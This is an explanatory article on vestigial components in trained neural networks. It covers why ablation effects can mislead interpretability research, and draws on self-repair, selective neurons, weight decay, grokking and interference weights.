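# How vestigial components mislead ablation-based interpretability of trained networks

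## What is a vestigial component, and what does an ablation measure?

A vestigial component is a part of a trained neural network that did useful work earlier in training but does little or none in the finished network. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks arrive at their outputs, often study a part by ablation, which means replacing its output with a stand-in value and measuring what changes. If the network gets worse, they conclude that the part was doing something useful. Vestigial components are one reason that conclusion, or its converse, can be wrong.

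### Weights, components and checkpoints

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each step feeds into the next. The weights usually start out random. During training, a program runs the network on examples, computes a single number for how bad the outputs were (the training loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. This procedure is usually called stochastic gradient descent.

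A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Sean Trott's *How a model got its weights* defines the model's loss in the standard way, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 3.0 if it was one in twenty. Researchers report losses averaged over very many tokens, so a change that matters a lot for one kind of sentence may hardly show in the average.

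The smallest unit in a network is a neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. In image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as cats and lorries, researchers often treat a whole channel (one filter swept across the picture) as a single neuron. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain both blocks of neurons and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and each one before it, then copies over a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. These weights form the head's attention pattern, which researchers can inspect.

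Heads and neuron blocks do not pass their results down a chain. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which everything later reads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out, leaving aside a rescaling step:

residual stream after layer *n* = initial token values + the outputs of all heads and neuron blocks in layers 1 to *n*

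This makes ablation easy, because a researcher can replace one term of the sum and let the rest of the calculation run. The later parts then receive a different sum, which may change their outputs.

Here, a component is any part of a network that can be removed separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a single weight. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. The best-known example explains how a small transformer continues the sequence A B C A B with C. One head adds information to each token about the token before it, so the first C carries a trace of B. A later head, called an induction head, uses that trace at the second B to find the first C and predict C again.

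A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training. Most interpretability work uses only the final checkpoint, although some public families of language models, such as Pythia, include checkpoints from the whole run.

### What the ablation effect is

The ablation effect of a component is the loss with the component ablated minus the loss of the intact network, the trained network with nothing ablated. Suppose the intact network has a loss of 2.10. With invented figures for two heads:

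Head A: 2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35  
Head B: 2.11 − 2.10 = 0.01

Head A is load-bearing, meaning that removing it harms the behaviour under study. Head B looks dispensable. A negative effect would mean the network does better without the component. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) calls the same before-and-after difference in loss an "ablation score". The sign of the effect can differ between papers, though, since many track a score that should be high instead of a loss that should be low. Barez and colleagues subtract the ablated score from the intact one, so useful components come out positive, while McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, subtract the intact score from the ablated one, so useful components come out negative.

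Ablations differ in the stand-in value they use for a component's output, and this choice can change the result. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a collection of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input. Zero is the simplest choice, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that it has no special meaning inside a network, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls it arbitrary.

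So an ablation effect depends on the component, the replacement value, the output measure, how the rest of the network reacts, and the inputs. For example, a head that lowers the loss by 0.5 on one token in fifty, and does nothing elsewhere, has an average effect of 0.01, the same as head B.

A component's direct effect is its own contribution to the answer, which is lost when the component is removed from the residual stream. An ablation measures the total effect, which also includes any resulting changes in what later components do. In the 7-billion-parameter language model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also break whatever relies on it. The total was smaller because of self-repair, in which other components change what they contribute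 after an ablation and partly restore the behaviour. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. If ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up about 0.3.

One source of self-repair is a backup, a component that has little effect in the intact network but a larger one once another component is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate, whose output stays on as long as either of its two inputs is on. When both inputs are on, turning one off changes nothing because the other keeps the output on, so the lack of change does not show that the input was idle.

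### The two claims in the word "vestigial"

A component is vestigial if it once did useful work but does little or no useful work in the finished, intact network. Ablating it at some earlier checkpoint would have harmed the network. Ablating it in the finished network provides evidence only about its present role, not about whether it was once useful. Similarly, Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but doesn't show whether the head's formation gave rise to the ability.

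Repeating the ablation at checkpoints throughout training shows how a component's effect changes. Trott and a co-author did this in a small language model, Pythia-14m, for attention heads that link an ambiguous word (such as "lamb") back to the word that settles its meaning (such as "marinated"). Ablating those heads made no difference at the earliest checkpoints, when the model could not yet tell the meanings apart, and impaired it from then on. For a vestigial component, the effect of ablation would instead appear and then fade.

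*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) follows three attention heads of a language model on one test task and finds something close to this in two of them. One contributed early in training, and the other was prominent at step 3,000. By step 32,000 of 143,000, removing either one improved the measured result, while the third head still contributed positively at the end of training. The two heads fit the claim of past usefulness well. They fit the claim of present uselessness less well, because a head whose removal helps is still active, and a head that is useless for one task may be useful for others. The evidence supports little more than calling them "vestigial for this task". The better-documented cases come from image classifiers, chiefly the class-selective neurons that Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in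 *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, traced to the first few passes through the training data.

Some parts of a network never did anything useful, so they are not vestigial. Interference weights are one suspected example. These are connections between interpretable units that are irrelevant or harmful to behaviour and exist because many connections share limited space. In the finished network, they may look just like vestigial components. Other components are only partly vestigial because they now do something else or contribute less than before. The trace of the earlier function in such a component is called a partial residue.

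The definition also leaves open what a leftover would do in a damaged network. Some may be inert, having no effect whatever else is removed. Others could be backups that are idle in the intact network and become active when the main route fails. Removing a single component from the intact network cannot distinguish the two. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, on a task where the model should complete a sentence with the name Bob rather than Alice. While the main heads are supplying "Bob", the backup heads look fairly unimportant. Adding the separate effects of removing each group predicts that Bob would still lead by 0.687 with both groups removed. When both were removed together, Alice led by 0.369.

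*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this blind spot in GPT-2 small by scoring how well different measurements identify dormant backup heads, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Across 20 versions of the test, single ablation of the intact network scored between 0.39 and 0.48. Measurements that accounted for what happens after the main heads are removed scored at least 0.97, but they require knowing which main heads to remove. Proving that a component is inert is harder, because one would have to test it under every combination of other removals, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads alone.

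A backup also isn't necessarily a leftover. These two experiments give no evidence about whether the backups in GPT-2 small once did the main heads' job. The backups could have been spare capacity from the start.

### Where the idea comes from

Biologists have long used "vestigial" for structures such as the hind limbs of whales, which have lost most or all of an ancestral function. Naomi Saphra, then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, applied the word to interpretability in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. The title is her name for methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how training produced it. She objects that people see a tidy pattern in a finished network, such as attention that follows grammar or a neuron that responds to one topic, and assign it a purpose. Such patterns are structural signatures, visible signs of function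 that researchers can find without ablation, and Saphra asks how anyone knows that the network uses them.

A structure in a trained network may have several other explanations, each with a parallel in evolution. It may have lost its original function during training, as the human tailbone did during evolution. It may have been an early step toward something else, as light sensing was toward the eye. It may have lost out to a competing structure, as eyesight can in an animal with a keen sense of smell. Or it may be a by-product that never had a function, like junk DNA. Only the first kind is a vestige in the strict sense, but the others could mislead an observer of the finished network in much the same way.

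She expects networks to contain vestigial components because early training differs so much from late training. Language models at first behave like simple tables of which words follow which, and pick up longer-range structure later. Trott describes work supporting this premise, in which the predictions of models with about 124 million parameters most resembled plain word frequencies around step 1,000, and then two-, three-, four- and five-word statistics in turn. Because this evidence is about outputs, it makes vestigial components plausible but doesn't show that the parts behind the early predictions are still there at the end of training. The essay argues largely by analogy and doesn't demonstrate a vestigial component either.

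Saphra proposes that anyone who analyses a trained model should run the same analysis on several intermediate checkpoints and see whether the explanation still makes sense. In one respect, this puts interpretability researchers in a better position than biologists, who generally base claims of vestigiality on comparisons with related species. Researchers can run earlier versions of the network itself if the checkpoints were saved.

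She also concedes that watching training is not enough for causal claims, which require interventions, just as research on antibiotic resistance has to expose bacteria to antibiotics. Even claims drawn from training dynamics may need experimental confirmation. She accepts too that some questions can be answered without a model's training history. Researchers can tell from a finished model that a neuron activates when some property is present, much as people knew that eyes see long before Darwin.

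In Quanta Magazine's September 2025 interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra responded to the argument that ablation is already an intervention. If shutting off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron might be part of the mechanism for French, or it might interact so strongly with the rest of the model that disturbing it causes many kinds of damage. Timing can help distinguish these cases, because a structure responsible for a function should arise together with it. She cited a language model in which an internal structure formed just before the model improved sharply on difficult grammar. This evidence is hard to get because companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and seeing more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

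*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, makes the broadest version of the case. They describe models as snapshots of a process and want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, whereas the usual question is why it gave a certain output. They think an adequate science would let people predict what a training run will produce, intervene when it goes wrong, and eventually design runs to specification. They complain that most circuit studies examine one model, often at one checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the circuit exists in a model trained from a different random start. Vestigial components are a small part of their argument, and their example is selective neurons in image classifiers. Saphra is one of the paper's six authors, so the paper extends her view more than it independently confirms it.

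A component's history is further evidence about how to interpret its ablation effect, which self-repair and backups make ambiguous. Someone who only wants to know what the finished network computes could fairly object that a component's past is irrelevant if it does nothing now. The objection would hold if ablation effects reliably measured function. It matters more for ablation than the broader objections Biderman and colleagues answer, such as engineers' view that testing and patching suffice and sceptics' view that networks are too complicated for theory.

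### The errors at issue

Researchers can therefore make three kinds of mistakes. They can attribute a function to an unused component, for instance by including a head in a circuit because of its attention pattern when nothing in the intact network depends on that head. They can dismiss a working component as vestigial because self-repair hid the damage from ablating it. They can also credit a function to the wrong component, as when a backup takes over after an ablation and is credited with work that another component does in the intact network.

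## Do trained networks keep parts they no longer use, and why?

Image classifiers contain many neurons that respond mainly to one class of picture. A neuron that is active almost only for lorries seems to help the network recognise them. Ablation studies found little support for this interpretation, and later research into the training history suggested a reason.

### Selective neurons that the network hardly needs

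In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared each neuron's class selectivity with the harm from ablating it (setting its output to zero) in three kinds of image classifier: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). In the digit network, selectivity barely predicted harm (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, more selective neurons tended to matter less (rank correlation −0.428), and nearly all of this relationship came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, ablating highly selective neurons did no more harm than ablating unselective ones.

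This could simply be because an average over all pictures can hide serious damage to one class. With a thousand classes, getting every picture in one class wrong would lower overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes two earlier results that point this way. Zhou and colleagues found that ablating selective neurons hurt particular classes, but gains in other classes could hide the loss in overall accuracy. Amjad and colleagues found that selectivity looked unimportant when they ablated single neurons but beneficial when they ablated groups, as one would expect if several neurons carry the same information.

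Leavitt and Morcos got round the problem by changing training instead of the finished network. They added a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that rewards or punishes some property of the network, in this case selectivity:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity in all the neurons at once during training, so no selective copies are left to take over. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% at α = −1, while mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. At α = −3, accuracy was back near its original level and selectivity was 0.12. A similar network for CIFAR-10 could lose about 95% of its selectivity with a drop of roughly two points in accuracy. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy, and at α = 5 the ResNet-18 classified only about a quarter of the images correctly. Even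 the most selective combinations of neurons became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalised networks had not just moved their selectivity into combinations.

These experiments handle redundancy better than single ablations can, but they involve different networks. A network trained under the penalty may learn a solution that an ordinary network doesn't use, so its good accuracy doesn't prove that selective neurons in the ordinary network are unused. That accuracy does make it puzzling that ordinary networks learn so much selectivity.

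### Selectivity rises and falls early in training

Ranadive and colleagues looked for the answer in the training history. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training pictures. At every epoch they measured each neuron's selectivity on 50,000 held-out pictures, using essentially the same index as the two earlier studies:

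selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity on the class that activates it most, μ_rest is its average activity on all the other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 3.0 on lorries and 0.5 on everything else scores 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to lorries scores 1.

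The main body of a ResNet-50 has four modules, numbered 4 to 7. Selectivity rose in all four within the first 2,000 batches of training, about a fifth of the first epoch. It dropped in modules 4, 5 and 6 over the next few epochs and slowly levelled off. It settled at around 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5 and around 0.4 in module 6. It stayed high in module 7, nearest the output, at around 0.7.

To test whether the selective neurons were doing anything, they ablated neurons at different points in training. In one module at a time, they set neurons to zero from most to least selective and measured accuracy as they ablated more. As a control, they ablated neurons in random order. Because networks are much less accurate early in training, they rescaled accuracy at each epoch to run from 0 to 100. They summarised each run by the area under its accuracy curve, which is small when accuracy collapses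 after few ablations.

In modules 4 and 6, the area under the curve for selective ablation was smallest in the first epochs and then grew, so removing the selective neurons did more relative damage early in training than later. The curves for random ablation hardly changed. Without this control, the result might only show that young networks are fragile. Module 5 showed the trend less clearly. In module 7, selective ablation did more damage than random ablation throughout training, which makes sense for layers that feed the final decision.

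However, in modules 4 to 6, ablating random neurons did more damage at every epoch than ablating the same number of selective neurons. The experiment therefore shows that modestly important neurons became less important, not that an essential group became useless.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selectivity appears so early in training because the network is still close to linear, meaning that its layers do little more than pass on weighted sums. The early and late layers can share one crude solution, with late layers using class information directly from early ones. They found that in six networks, the activity patterns of early and late modules were very similar in the first few epochs and much less so afterwards. This fits the explanation, but they didn't test whether making the network less linear at the start would prevent the rise in selectivity.

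### Suppressing selectivity from epoch 0 or epoch 5

They then applied the selectivity regulariser to modules 4, 5 and 6 at strength −20, either from the start of training or from epoch 5, after selectivity had peaked. Starting at epoch 5 removed most of the remaining selectivity, yet the networks did almost as well as untouched ones. Starting at epoch 0 prevented the peak and clearly lowered average accuracy across five networks. Starting at any epoch from 1 to 4 was about as harmless as starting at epoch 5, which places the sensitive period in the first epoch. Most of these runs stopped at epoch 20, but in a 60-epoch run, the network penalised from the start still hadn't caught up.

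The result from epoch 5 is good evidence that an image classifier can do without selectivity in these modules after the first few epochs. The result from epoch 0 is harder to interpret, because the penalty can outweigh the classification task at the start. A network guessing among a thousand classes has a loss of about 6.9, and at strength −20 a mean selectivity of 0.4 adds 8 to that. Any penalty that strong might disrupt the first epoch, whatever property it targets. Two other results fit this possibility. Rewarding selectivity in the first epoch also did harm, even at strength 1, and networks penalised from the start predicted a few classes too often in the early epochs. A comparison with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help show whether the harm comes from the loss of selectivity or from the strength of the penalty.

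Early selectivity also isn't necessary for final accuracy. When the penalty ended after four epochs, the network recovered its lost accuracy by epoch 20. Applying the penalty from epoch 0 also harmed the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, although their early rise in selectivity was visible only in modules 6 and 7.

### Leftover neurons or leftover selectivity?

Ranadive and colleagues call the selective neurons of the finished network a vestige of early training. Their data support this for the population more than for any one neuron, because they report averages per module and rankings by selectivity and don't follow single neurons from one epoch to the next. A neuron that scores 0.6 at epoch 90 may have scored highly since the first epoch, or it may have become selective later, while neurons that were selective at the start lost their preference. In the second case, it never did the early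 work and isn't strictly vestigial. Tracking each neuron's score across the checkpoints would largely settle this.

The damage done by selective neurons is less general than Biderman and colleagues suggest. They treat the question as largely settled, saying that selective neurons were found to damage performance and that the training history then explained them as a remnant of early training. Reducing selectivity improved accuracy in the ResNet-18, but in the other networks that Leavitt and Morcos tested, it made little difference or lowered accuracy slightly. All of these networks are image classifiers, and Ranadive and colleagues themselves warn that the finding may not carry over to language models.

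A possible parallel comes from simulations of the brain. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) studies recurrent networks of spiking neurons that include a model of von Economo cells, large spindle-shaped neurons found in a few brain regions. Networks with these cells learned their task more reliably, but 80% of the networks kept full performance when the cells were removed after training. The paper compares the cells to scaffolding. However, the modellers added this whole cell type on purpose, and the other 20% of networks still needed it, so the result shows only that a component can help a network learn a task without being needed to perform it afterward.

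### Why training may leave unused parts in place

During training, the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight, pushes that weight in whichever direction lowers the loss. Weight decay also shrinks the weight by a small fraction at every step, regardless of what the weight does. If a part has stopped affecting the loss, the slope is close to zero, so the gradient does little to preserve or remove the part, and only weight decay shrinks it.

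If a neuron has several incoming weights and one outgoing weight, the gradient on the incoming weights has the outgoing weight as a factor. Once the outgoing weight is near zero, the incoming weights receive almost no gradient, so the neuron can keep responding to lorries, for example, long after later layers have stopped using its output. The gradient on the outgoing weight depends on the neuron's activity and the network's remaining errors, so a neuron that is still active can come back into use if its activity correlates with those errors.

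The speed of decay is easy to work out for AdamW, the usual optimiser (the rule for updating weights) in language-model training. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, write its update as

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × scaled gradient

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the strength of weight decay. With no gradient, each step just multiplies the weight by (1 − ηλ). Since ηλ is small, the weight after T steps is approximately

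w(T) = w(0) × exp(−λ × sum of the learning rates over the T steps)

Language-model developers typically set the weight decay coefficient λ to 0.1. With a mean learning rate of 0.0005, the decay exponent after 40,000 steps is −0.1 × 0.0005 × 40,000 = −2, which leaves 14% of an unused weight. After 300,000 steps the exponent is −15, and almost nothing remains.

| Steps without a gradient | Share of a weight left | Share of a product of two weights left |
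|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 61% | 37% |
| 40,000 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 300,000 | 0.00003% | practically none |

*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) expresses the same idea as a timescale, 1/(ηλ), over which old updates fade from the weights. Here that is 20,000 steps. A component that stopped being used within the last 20,000 to 40,000 steps should therefore still be visible, while a much older one should be gone.

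When a weight becomes idle also matters, because developers usually lower the learning rate during training. Suppose the rate falls linearly to zero over the 300,000 steps, with the same mean. A weight that becomes idle halfway through then undergoes only a quarter of the total decay, and about 2% of it survives. If it becomes idle after 80% of the run, about 55% survives. So if this formula captures the main factor, leftovers from late in training should be much more common than leftovers from the beginning.

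The right-hand column of the table applies to attention heads. A head's attention pattern depends on the product of its query and key matrices, and what it copies depends on the product of two other matrices. Weight decay shrinks both matrices in each pair, so an unused product shrinks twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as either matrix alone.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, show that weight decay does more to a product of matrices than change how fast it shrinks. In a simple linear network with two matrices, decay of strength λ removes every learned pattern of strength λ or less and weakens the others by λ. By their formula, a decay of 0.4 reduces patterns of strength 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 to 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With a single matrix, all five would shrink by the same factor and none would vanish. Decay can therefore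 delete a pattern that was still slightly useful from an attention head. They also found signs of this effect in the attention weights of the large language model Llama 2 and an image transformer.

### Where the simple formula breaks down

How quickly an unused weight shrinks also depends on the optimiser. Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If the decay term is added to the gradient before that division, it is the unused weight's whole gradient, and Adam scales it up so that the weight moves towards zero by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small the weight already is. At a learning rate of 0.0005, a weight of 0.05 would need on the order of a hundred steps to get there once the running estimate has adjusted. AdamW applies decay separately, so the exponential formula suits it better. But AdamW also scales up tiny gradients,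 so noise can keep a nearly useless weight moving when, by the formula, it should fade.

Normalisation layers rescale a signal to a standard size, so shrinking all the weights just before one has almost no effect on the layer's output. Weight decay can therefore make those weights very small without noticeably weakening the part's output.

Ranadive and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9. Momentum carries most of each step into the next, which speeds up decay about tenfold. At roughly 5,000 steps per epoch, a weight that fell idle after epoch 5 should have shrunk to less than a hundred-thousandth of its size by epoch 30, provided the learning rate stayed at 0.1 until then. Slow decay therefore can't explain why selective neurons remain at epoch 90.

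Normalisation could partly explain this, since a standard ResNet-50 has a normalisation layer after every convolution. The selectivity index could also mislead because it is a ratio, so a neuron whose activity falls to a tenth of its former level on all classes keeps practically the same score. A simpler possibility is that the neurons still contribute a little to the network's output and so still receive a gradient. That would make them only partly vestigial, but nobody has separated this explanation from the other two.

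### The clean-up phase in modular addition

In at least one well-studied case, weight decay removes an old solution. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of all possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After around 10,000 steps, it rapidly became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

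The finished network uses five frequencies to turn each number into angles on a circle, then adds the angles. Knowing this let the researchers measure the old solution, memorisation, separately from the new circuit. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured the loss on the training pairs to see how well memorisation does without the circuit. They also kept only those frequencies to see how well the circuit does on its own.

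The network memorised until step 1,400, and the circuit formed between then and step 9,400. During that time, memorisation on its own performed steadily worse, but the ordinary training loss stayed flat because the circuit was taking over. In the clean-up phase, from step 9,400 to step 14,000, the total size of the weights dropped sharply and the loss on unseen pairs finally fell. In their interpretation, the circuit did the same job with smaller weights, so weight decay favoured dropping the memorised solution.

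The training settings made this clean-up unusually quick. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, an idle weight shrinks by 0.1% per step and would fall to 1% of its starting size during the clean-up phase alone. In the language-model example above, the same shrinkage takes about 92,000 steps. So the loss of unused weights in a toy network doesn't imply that a large language model has lost its own.

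The clean-up may also have been incomplete. When Nanda and colleagues removed nearly everything outside the five frequencies from the finished network's output, the loss fell by 70%, though from a level that was already tiny. What they removed was slightly harmful, and could have been a remnant of memorisation or just noise. They tracked the two solutions through the network's output, so their measurements don't identify particular neurons or heads that memorised first and then became idle.

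### What decides whether an old mechanism goes

Many different weight settings can fit the same training data perfectly. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) proves that after a network reaches this set of solutions, if the learning rate and weight decay are very small, the loss gradient only keeps the network in the set, while weight decay moves it along the set towards smaller weights. An old mechanism should therefore disappear if the network can lose it, fit the data just as well and end up with smaller weights overall.

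His simplest example shows that this doesn't always mean pruning. A network with two weights learns from a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2, so it fits perfectly whenever its weights add up to 2. Training first takes it to about (0, 2), with one weight idle. Decay then brings the idle weight into use by moving the network to (1, 1), where the sum of the squared weights is 2 instead of 4. In the products that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, decay removes weak patterns instead, so its effect on unused parts depends on how the network combines its weights.

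The strength of decay also matters. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps the outcomes of 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23, in a simple network without attention. Depending on the learning rate and decay, the network memorised, grokked, fitted the data and then forgot it, or never fitted it. In the example runs, learning rate times decay was about 0.00003 for memorising, 0.0003 for grokking and 0.002 for forgetting. Too little decay left the memorised solution in place, and too much destroyed a solution the network still needed.

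The timing of weight decay can matter even when its strength is right. In the theoretical model in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), a network keeps memorising if weight decay is applied only after it has settled into doing so. Decay shrinks the weights, but the network already fits the training data so well that hardly any gradient is left to build the general solution. On this account, an old mechanism disappears only if its replacement has already begun to form.

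The most detailed evidence on individual neurons comes from Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained small networks, with 256 neurons in the layer they studied, on addition modulo 31. When the networks first fitted the training data, the outgoing weights were nearly equal in size across the layer. By the time the networks grokked, the computation had concentrated in fewer neurons, and about 84 of the 256 ended up nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average.

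They explain that a neuron stays in use if its learning signal is large relative to the part of its update that doesn't come from the gradient, such as weight decay. To test this, they made the learning signal the same size for every neuron without changing its direction. The layer no longer had nearly unused neurons, and the computation spread across almost all of it, but accuracy on unseen pairs fell by about two points. So the neurons had been idle because of the training method, not because the task required it.

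These 84 neurons are good candidates for vestigial components, because they had normal-sized outgoing weights while the network was memorising. Confirming that they are vestigial would require ablating them at that stage and showing that they were helping. Idle neurons can still be useful if the task changes. When Sager and colleagues switched the task from addition to subtraction, networks with many idle neurons adapted about twice as fast, largely by using those neurons.

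Other work from 2026 describes a similar balance in more general terms. *Learning Under Forgetting* treats training as repeated exposure counteracting constant fading, and finds that a network can keep one pattern and lose another shown equally often, depending on the history of training. *Learning to Forget* notes that ordinary weight decay applies one fixed rate to every weight, so it can't target those that have become useless. For networks that must keep learning as their data change, it proposes learning a separate rate for each weight.

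Researchers also disagree about whether grokking needs a clean-up. The networks of Nanda and colleagues didn't grok without weight decay or some other regulariser. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports modular-arithmetic networks that grokked with no weight decay while their weights kept growing, and takes this as evidence against the clean-up account. The result shows that networks can grok without shrinking weights, but not what happened to the memorised solution in those networks. A new circuit can produce the right answers by outweighing an old one that is still there, so high accuracy on unseen pairs doesn't show that the old circuit is gone.

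## Why can a part have large weights or a clear pattern and still no ablation effect?

The size of a connection's weight determines how strongly one unit affects another when the first is active, but not whether that effect ever changes the network's output. Ablating a large connection can have no effect because its source and target are never relevant at the same time, because other paths outweigh it, or because no later part of the network uses its result.

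*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a tiny example with three hidden units. The working unit carries the input to the output. An unread unit has no connection to the output, so nothing it holds can matter. A silent unit does have a connection to the output but never becomes active. Ablating the unread unit or the silent one changes nothing, although one might respond clearly to the input and the other might have a large outgoing weight. Like the class preferences of neurons in image classifiers, these are structural signatures, and they leave open whether the network uses the unit. (A backup that takes over after the ablation is another reason for a zero effect.)

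### Attention patterns that move almost nothing

In language models, researchers look most often at attention patterns. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors, one for each token it attends to, and *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) pointed out that the pattern leaves out how long those vectors are. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a vector of length 0.1, that vector contributes a length of 0.09 to the output. If the remaining 0.1 goes to a vector of length 5, that one contributes 0.5. When all the vectors are close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing, even if its pattern is clear.

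Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, scored the inactivity of attention heads in 14 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used twelve scores, some based on a head's attention pattern and others on the length of its vectors or output. They then set the most inactive-looking heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. With the best score for each model, they could remove about 12% of the heads on average and stay within 1% of the original accuracy. Heavy attention to the first token, the usual pattern-based sign of inactivity, identified fewer than 5%. Output length was the better guide in most models, though first-token attention was slightly better in three.

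Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads afresh for each input, so their result doesn't mean that 12% of heads are permanently idle. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that matters a great deal for text from GitHub but is dormant on text from Wikipedia. Someone who ablated it only on Wikipedia text would wrongly conclude that the model had no use for it.

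### How shared space creates large idle connections

Interference weights have a different origin. Networks seem to represent many more features (interpretable properties, such as "this text is in Chinese") than they have dimensions to store them in, so the features' directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied its effect on connections in a network that squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

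recovered x = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix WᵀW holds the effective connections between features. The network only has to copy each feature to itself, so the connections between different features serve no purpose.

The network can represent five features in two dimensions by arranging their directions as a pentagon. If each direction has length 1, every feature connects to itself with weight 1, to its two neighbours with weight 0.31 and to the other two with weight −0.81. The −0.81 weights are nearly as large in magnitude as the useful weight. When only the source feature is active, a −0.81 weight makes the other feature's output negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is the correct value. The weight causes an error only when both features are active, because it then reduces an output that should be positive. If that rarely happens, the weight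 adds little to the loss, so training does little to remove it.

In a larger toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, Olah and colleagues compared two training runs from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, the sizes of the useful and interference weights overlapped, so no size threshold could separate them. They present all of these results as preliminary, but *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested the toy model more directly by ranking its connections and deleting low-ranked ones. The pruned network had a lower loss than the intact one, so some of the deleted connections had been increasing the loss.

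### Virtual weights in a one-layer transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a transformer trained on real text (English and computer code). Their model, built at the AI company Anthropic, has one layer and 2.9 million parameters.

They rewrote the model in terms of virtual weights, which are direct connections between interpretable units, computed by multiplying the matrices in between. For example, each of the model's 4,096 tokens writes 256 numbers into the residual stream, and the score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of the 256 numbers there. Multiplying the matrix of numbers that tokens write by the matrix of weights in those sums gives one virtual weight for every pair of tokens, or 16.8 million. These are computed from only 2.1 million stored numbers, so training can't set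 each virtual weight separately.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues replaced the neuron block with a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the block using more interpretable features, in this case 4,096 of them. They kept the transcoder's remaining error as a correction. The model's inputs are its 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, and it has four attention heads, which gives these totals:

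| Virtual weights | Number |
|---|---|
| Input to next-token score | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to next-token score | 16.8 million |
| Input to next-token score, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs that set the attention patterns | 104.9 million |
| All | about 331 million |

Researchers can delete a single virtual weight from the rewritten model but not from the original, where it shares its stored numbers with many others, so it isn't quite a component in the ordinary sense.

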